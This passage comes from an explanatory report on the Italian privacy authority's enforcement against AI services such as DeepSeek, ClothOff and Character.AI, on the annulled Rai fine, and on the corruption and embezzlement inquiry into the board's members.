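The finding about China is the most politically important and the one the board explained least. Article 32 covers data security, but the board described no security weakness. Romano points to the GDPR's rules on transfers, which allow data to go to a country without an EU adequacy decision, such as China, only with safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The board did not use those rules. One possible reason is a technical point from the Replika case, that data users send directly to a foreign company are not "transferred" in the legal sense. The order also shows signs of haste, since it dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order itself.

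Commentators disagree about whether the block is provisional or definitive. The order calls it a "definitive limitation", and Romano reads it that way. But the board imposed it "as a matter of urgency" during the investigation, and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end. The press release leaves out the word "definitive", which probably added to the confusion. The best reading is that the limitation stays in force until the Garante or a court changes it. Unlike an order signed by the president alone, it did not need confirmation within a month.

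The block had limited practical effect. The companies had already withdrawn the app from the Apple and Google stores before the board met. The website was still open to existing users that day, and new users had difficulty registering only because of what DeepSeek described as large-scale malicious attacks. The order was addressed to the two companies and did not require Italian internet providers to block anything.

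The order also did not cover DeepSeek's downloadable models. Someone who runs a copy on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek, and an Italian firm that offers a copy to customers is itself the data controller. The order covers only what the two companies do with data through their own service, and a privacy order against them could go no further.

Outside Italy, France's privacy authority said it would question DeepSeek, South Korea temporarily banned the service, and Australia and Taiwan restricted it. The Italian authority has published no outcome of its investigation since January 2025 and appears not to have imposed a fine.

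### ClothOff and the deepfake warning

ClothOff lets a user upload a picture of someone and returns a fake nude version, with options to change the pose or swap the face. The people most at risk are those in the photographs, whereas in the Replika and DeepSeek cases the Garante was mainly protecting users. The company behind ClothOff, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., is based in the British Virgin Islands.

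Liguori and Ciapparelli summarise the three violations on which the urgent order of 1 October 2025 (no. 574) is based. The company had no effective means of keeping minors off the service or of stopping users from uploading photos of children. It lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people in the photos, including biometric data. It also printed the word "Fake" on the images so faintly that a user could easily remove it.

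The last of these complaints is odd, because a bolder label would help viewers recognise a fake but the woman in the picture would still not have agreed to it. Liguori and Ciapparelli describe the order as restricting the use of data for Italian users, so it gives little protection to an Italian whose photo someone uploads from another country.

On 18 December 2025 the board followed the order with a general warning about deepfakes. When the Garante announced the warning in January 2026, it named Grok, ChatGPT and ClothOff. A warning suits general-purpose services such as Grok and ChatGPT because they have many lawful uses, and the Garante could hardly shut them down over a single use. ClothOff was already under an order, so its inclusion suggests that the Garante did not consider the matter closed.

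In July 2026 the Garante also issued a decision on AI-altered clips of Enrico Mentana, a well-known television journalist. That case began with specific clips of one person, whereas the order against ClothOff targeted a tool that can produce fakes of anyone.

### Character.AI

The same month, the Garante fined another maker of companion chatbots, Character Technologies Inc., €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a wire story of 9 July 2026. The American company operates Character.AI, which lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante found gaps in the privacy notice and weaknesses in the protection of minors and in age verification. The company had also been late in writing its data protection impact assessment and appointing an EU representative.

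Several of these faults resemble Luka's, but Luka's fine was more than thirty times as large. The wire story does not explain how the Garante set the amount, and the calculation for Luka is secret for now, so there is no way to tell whether the difference reflects turnover, the gravity of the violations or something else. This makes it harder for companies to work out what the Garante expects of them.

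### When a company abroad ignores an order

The companies' responses differed widely:

| Service | Company's home | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | Blocked Italian users, negotiated, made changes, then had the fine annulled |
| Replika | United States | Blocked Italian users, negotiated, made changes that worked poorly, ignored the formal charges, then challenged the fine |
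| Character.AI | United States | Wrote an impact assessment and appointed an EU representative, both late |
| DeepSeek | China | Withdrew its app from Italian stores, denied that EU law applied, left its website open |
| ClothOff | British Virgin Islands | No public sign that it obeyed |

The Garante had leverage over OpenAI and Luka because both wanted to return to Italy. It offered to suspend its orders in exchange for changes, and both companies accepted within months. DeepSeek said it had no interest in the Italian market, so a similar offer would have meant little to it. A service that makes money from fake nudes has even less to negotiate over, because no privacy notice or age gate would make its main product lawful.

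The Garante has strong powers on paper against a company that does not want to cooperate, but they are hard to enforce outside Europe. In the DeepSeek order, the board pointed out that disobedience is a crime under Article 170 of Italy's privacy code and can also bring a fine in the GDPR's upper bracket. The Garante can ask other European authorities for help, as it would have done with the Dutch if Luka had named its office, but the GDPR does not oblige an authority in China or the British Virgin Islands to assist. Italy would need a foreign state's cooperation to collect a fine from a company with no money or property in Europe, or to bring its managers to trial.

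A company that ignores the GDPR can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The remaining option is to put pressure on the businesses that connect the service to its users. App stores can remove an app, and internet providers can block a website, although a determined user can often get around the block. The limitation orders against DeepSeek and ClothOff bound only the companies themselves, and the board has since asked for stronger blocking powers.

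## What the board said about AI, and the dispute over its conduct

On 2 July 2026 Stanzione presented Parliament with the Garante's report on its work in 2025. AI came first in the authority's summary of the year. By then Scorza had resigned, Parliament had not replaced him, and Rome prosecutors were investigating all four people who had made the AI decisions.

### Stanzione's "new Cold War"

Stanzione, the Garante's president, compared the development of AI to "a sort of new Cold War", according to *IA Garante per la Privacy* (2026), a digest of his speech by the news aggregator Zazoom. He called AI the "new infrastructure of power" and the main field in which states compete for technological independence and supremacy. He also said that AI was becoming more important in war, and that information warfare puts democracies at a disadvantage because they have to protect pluralism and cannot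 let algorithms manipulate information without betraying their own principles.

This comparison fits the DeepSeek order, which concerned Chinese companies that store Italians' data in China, but it fits the other cases poorly. The companies the board has fined over chatbots, OpenAI, Luka and Character Technologies, are all American. The board faulted them for problems such as incomplete privacy notices and weak age checks, which have little to do with rivalry between states.

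Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025*, the summary for the press, gives a better idea of the authority's actual work on AI. Besides the measures on chatbots and deepfakes, it lists:

- preventive work against the mass collection of web data for training generative AI
- a favourable opinion on an AI service for schools, which came with guidelines for its use
- a warning to an Italian start-up whose plug-in analyses workplace chats to estimate employees' stress
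- the suspension of a facial recognition system at Milan's Linate airport, which kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive.

The board adopted 807 decisions in 2025, so the measures that made headlines abroad are a tiny share of the total.

According to the summary, the board addressed its December 2025 deepfake warning to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and ClothOff, and separately reminded the providers that they must build in data protection from the design stage. A warning to users does not take a site offline, which helps explain why the board wants stronger powers to block deepfake platforms. The authority reported 65 possible crimes to prosecutors in 2025, up from 16 the year before, and 54 of the 65 concerned sexually explicit images or videos shared without consent. It does not say how many of the images were made with AI.

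Cerrina Feroni's December 2025 interview, Associazione Cittadinanza Digitale's *Tra AI e dati personali la sfida di una democrazia digitale* (2025), deals with the personal data that Italy's public offices handle as they move services online and use more AI.

### Acting early and acting alone

The Garante's critics can object that it acted before its peers and that it bypassed the common European procedure. The first objection is weaker, because the ChatGPT order led to real changes within a month.

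Whether the Garante bypassed the European procedure depends on whether the service had a lead authority at the time. Neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek had one when the Garante issued its orders against them. OpenAI had one in Ireland by the time the Garante fined it, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine for that reason.

The Garante has not since become more willing to defer to Ireland. On 14 November 2026 it fined Meta €805 million, almost 54 times the OpenAI fine, over a Facebook feature that suggests photos from a user's phone to post. *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Meta argued the Irish authority had jurisdiction. The Garante answered that it was applying Article 122 of Italy's privacy code, which implements the EU's ePrivacy Directive, and that the directive has no one-stop-shop.

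That route could matter for AI services too. Under Article 122, a company needs free and informed consent to read anything stored on a person's phone, even if the data never leave the device and nobody suffers harm. The company cannot rely on legitimate interest instead, as OpenAI did for training. The Meta decision did not concern AI training, and Meta denies using the photos for it. But the Garante has reserved the right to examine a newer feature that processes phone photos in the cloud, according to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026). The rule wouldn't cover text that a developer collects from the open web, because that text is not on the user's device.

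### The fine on Rai

The dispute over the board's conduct began with a case about journalism. On 8 December 2024, *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster Rai, aired parts of a private phone call between Gennaro Sangiuliano, who was culture minister when the call took place, and his wife. The call concerned an appointment at the ministry. Sangiuliano and his wife both complained to the Garante the same day.

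Rai argued that the recording served an overriding public interest, because it showed that family pressure had influenced a minister's decision. On 23 October 2025 the board rejected this, fined Rai €150,000 and banned it from using the recording again, except as evidence in court. *La tutela dei dati personali tra diritto di cronaca e giornalismo d'inchiesta* (Maurelli, 2026) explains the board's reasoning. Italian privacy law lets journalists publish private information without consent if it is essential to a story of public interest. The board held that the audio was useful to the story but not essential, and that airing it was an editorial choice. It also stressed that the Italian constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

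Rai went to court on 21 November, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 22 January 2026. The judge held that the recording was indispensable because the public had to hear the tone of the demand to assess whether it could have swayed the minister, and because a paraphrase might have led viewers to suspect that the journalists had distorted it. The court also faulted the board for applying the standards of ordinary news reporting to investigative journalism, which Italian courts treat more generously.

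The court's second ground was that the board had acted too late. The Garante's own 2019 regulation gives it nine or twelve months to decide after receiving a complaint. The Garante argued that these limits were not binding, and cited a 2025 EU Court of Justice judgment on unfair commercial practices, according to which rigid deadlines can undermine effective penalties. The Court of Rome replied that people facing a penalty need to know when the threat ends, and that an authority that misses the deadline loses its power to punish. The Garante had taken about ten and a half months, so the court presumably applied the nine-month limit.

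In April 2026 it was still open whether the Garante would appeal.

### Could the time limits undo the AI fines?

The time-limit argument is most likely to matter for Luka. The board fined the company more than 26 months after the emergency order against Replika and over 13 months after the formal charges. Luka's challenge was still pending in May 2026. The OpenAI decision came 19 months after the emergency order, but the Court of Rome has annulled it on other grounds. Timing could matter in that case only if the Garante won an appeal on competence and a court then had to consider OpenAI's remaining objections.

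The time limits that the court cited in Rai's case run from the receipt of a complaint. The Garante opened the OpenAI and Luka cases on its own initiative, so Luka would have to persuade a judge that a similar limit applied and that the Garante had exceeded it. Other courts are also free to disagree with a first-instance ruling. But the reasoning is harder to dismiss as one judge's opinion because, as Maurelli points out, the judge relied on a January 2025 decision of the Court of Cassation that criticised leaving authorities with no final deadline for penalties.

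This argument probably doesn't apply to the orders against DeepSeek and ClothOff, since they restrict the use of data and do not punish anyone. A fine on DeepSeek would be easier to challenge on this ground, because the Garante opened that case in January 2025 and has still not closed it.

### *Report*'s allegations

*Report* broadcast the first episode of its investigation into the board on 2 November 2025, ten days after the board fined Rai. The programme therefore had a grievance against the people it was investigating, which is a reason to treat its claims with some care but does not make them false. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025) summarises the programme's allegations against each member. *Report* also accused the board as a whole of unjustified spending.

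| Member | *Report*'s allegation | Public reply to the accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanzione | Ties to the family of Sangiuliano's lawyers and to Link Campus University | Said he was "calm" |
| Cerrina Feroni | No separate allegation in Il Sole 24 Ore's summary | The board's joint denials |
| Ghiglia | Ties to Brothers of Italy, the prime minister's party, which *Report* linked to the Rai fine | Said *Report* took a piece of truth and twisted it |
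| Scorza | About a dozen clients of E-Lex, the law firm he founded and used to work for, had matters before the Garante | Denied any responsibility |

The annulment of the Rai fine does not settle the allegation against Ghiglia. The judge found that the board had misapplied the law on journalism and missed a deadline, and the board could have made either mistake without political pressure.

*Report* and the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* also claimed that all four members had entered the Garante's offices on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) denied this "absolutely" in a press release. It said that only Scorza had gone in, alone, shortly after eleven in the morning, that he had left a few minutes later, and that he could prove it.

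### The request for employees' emails

On 4 November 2025 the Garante's secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, wrote to the head of its IT department. Fanizza, an administrative judge, had been in the post for less than a month. According to *Report*, he asked for employees' emails to be extracted urgently, along with records of their use of the remote network and shared folders. The apparent aim was to find out who had leaked internal correspondence to the programme.

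The head of IT security told the staff about the request and called it unlawful. A staff assembly then voted unanimously to demand that the whole board resign. Fanizza resigned that evening without publicly explaining why, and the board replaced him with Luigi Montuori, a manager at the authority. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) still lists Montuori as secretary general.

How much the board knew is disputed. It denied any involvement in the letter and pointed out that employers who access such data may be breaking privacy law. *Report* then broadcast a recording of a staff meeting at which Fanizza suggested that he had not acted on his own. Ghiglia replied that the board had told Fanizza to look for the source of the leak by lawful means, but that it learned of the letter only at the meeting and would have stopped it. The published account of the recording is consistent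 with this, because Fanizza could have been referring to the general instruction. But the board's first statement, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports it, mentions only the letter, and the board would have been more candid if it had also disclosed the instruction then.

Ghiglia also refused to resign. An independent authority, he argued, could not step down because a television programme had targeted it.

### The criminal inquiry

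On 15 January 2026 the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, searched the Garante's offices. LaPresse (2026) reported that the Rome prosecutors' warrant named all four board members as suspects in alleged corruption and embezzlement. The police seized documents and the suspects' phones and computers, according to L'Unione Sarda's *From the butcher to the hairdresser*.

Cimmarusti describes the prosecutors' two theories in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*. They suspect the members of embezzlement, by claiming reimbursement for expenses unrelated to their duties and misusing an official car. The total was still "to be quantified". They also suspect corruption, alleging that the board let ITA Airways off with a purely formal sanction for data protection irregularities and that the members received "Volare" executive cards worth €6,000 each. A lawyer from E-Lex was the airline's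 data protection officer in 2022 and 2023.

Scorza resigned soon after the searches. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* quotes him as denying responsibility but saying that "the Garante needs credibility". He called his departure necessary for the institution and unfair to himself. He thought that staying would damage the authority's credibility, whereas Ghiglia thought that resigning under pressure would damage its independence. The other members stayed. Both positions are reasonable for someone who is innocent, but Scorza's does more for the companies and citizens who have to trust the authority during the inquiry.

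None of the published allegations concerns a generative AI case. Il Sole 24 Ore names ITA Airways and a €44 million fine for Meta as the cases at the centre of the inquiry. The Meta case is probably the one about the company's smart glasses, and *Report* had also criticised how that case was handled. L'Unione Sarda refers more broadly to opaque fines over the past two years, a period that includes the fines on OpenAI and Luka, but names neither company. The prosecutors also suspect the board of being too lenient with companies it had ties to, whereas OpenAI complained that the board had been too harsh. Luka could try to use the scandal in court, but it would need evidence that impropriety had affected its own case.

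### From June to December 2026

In June prosecutors at the Court of Auditors, which deals with the misuse of public money, made a separate claim for about €11,000 from the four members for 2021, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). Many taxi receipts did not show the route or any link to official business, and the Garante had reimbursed some of Stanzione's purchases at a butcher's shop in Rome. The claim covers only 2021 because the time limit for claims from that year was about to expire. The members still had the right to answer each item.

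The criminal investigators are examining much larger sums, including about €80,000 for a 2023 trip to Japan, nearly half of it for flights. They calculate that the board's costs rose by 46% between 2021 and 2024. An expensive trip is not a crime in itself, so the prosecutors will have to show that the spending had no official purpose. *Report* has the right to see the authority's spending records, according to Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy*.

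In his July address, almost six months after Scorza's departure, Stanzione called on Parliament to elect a fourth member urgently, Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. There is no sign that Parliament has elected one since.

A new dispute followed in November over a proposal to raise salaries at the authority by up to €50,000. Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026) quotes a *Corriere della Sera* article of 11 November, which said both board members and managers stood to benefit. It is unclear who made the proposal or whether anyone has approved it. The same article described the three remaining members and Scorza as still under investigation for corruption and embezzlement. As of early December 2026, there is no report that prosecutors have asked for a trial, and no court has ruled on any of the accusations.
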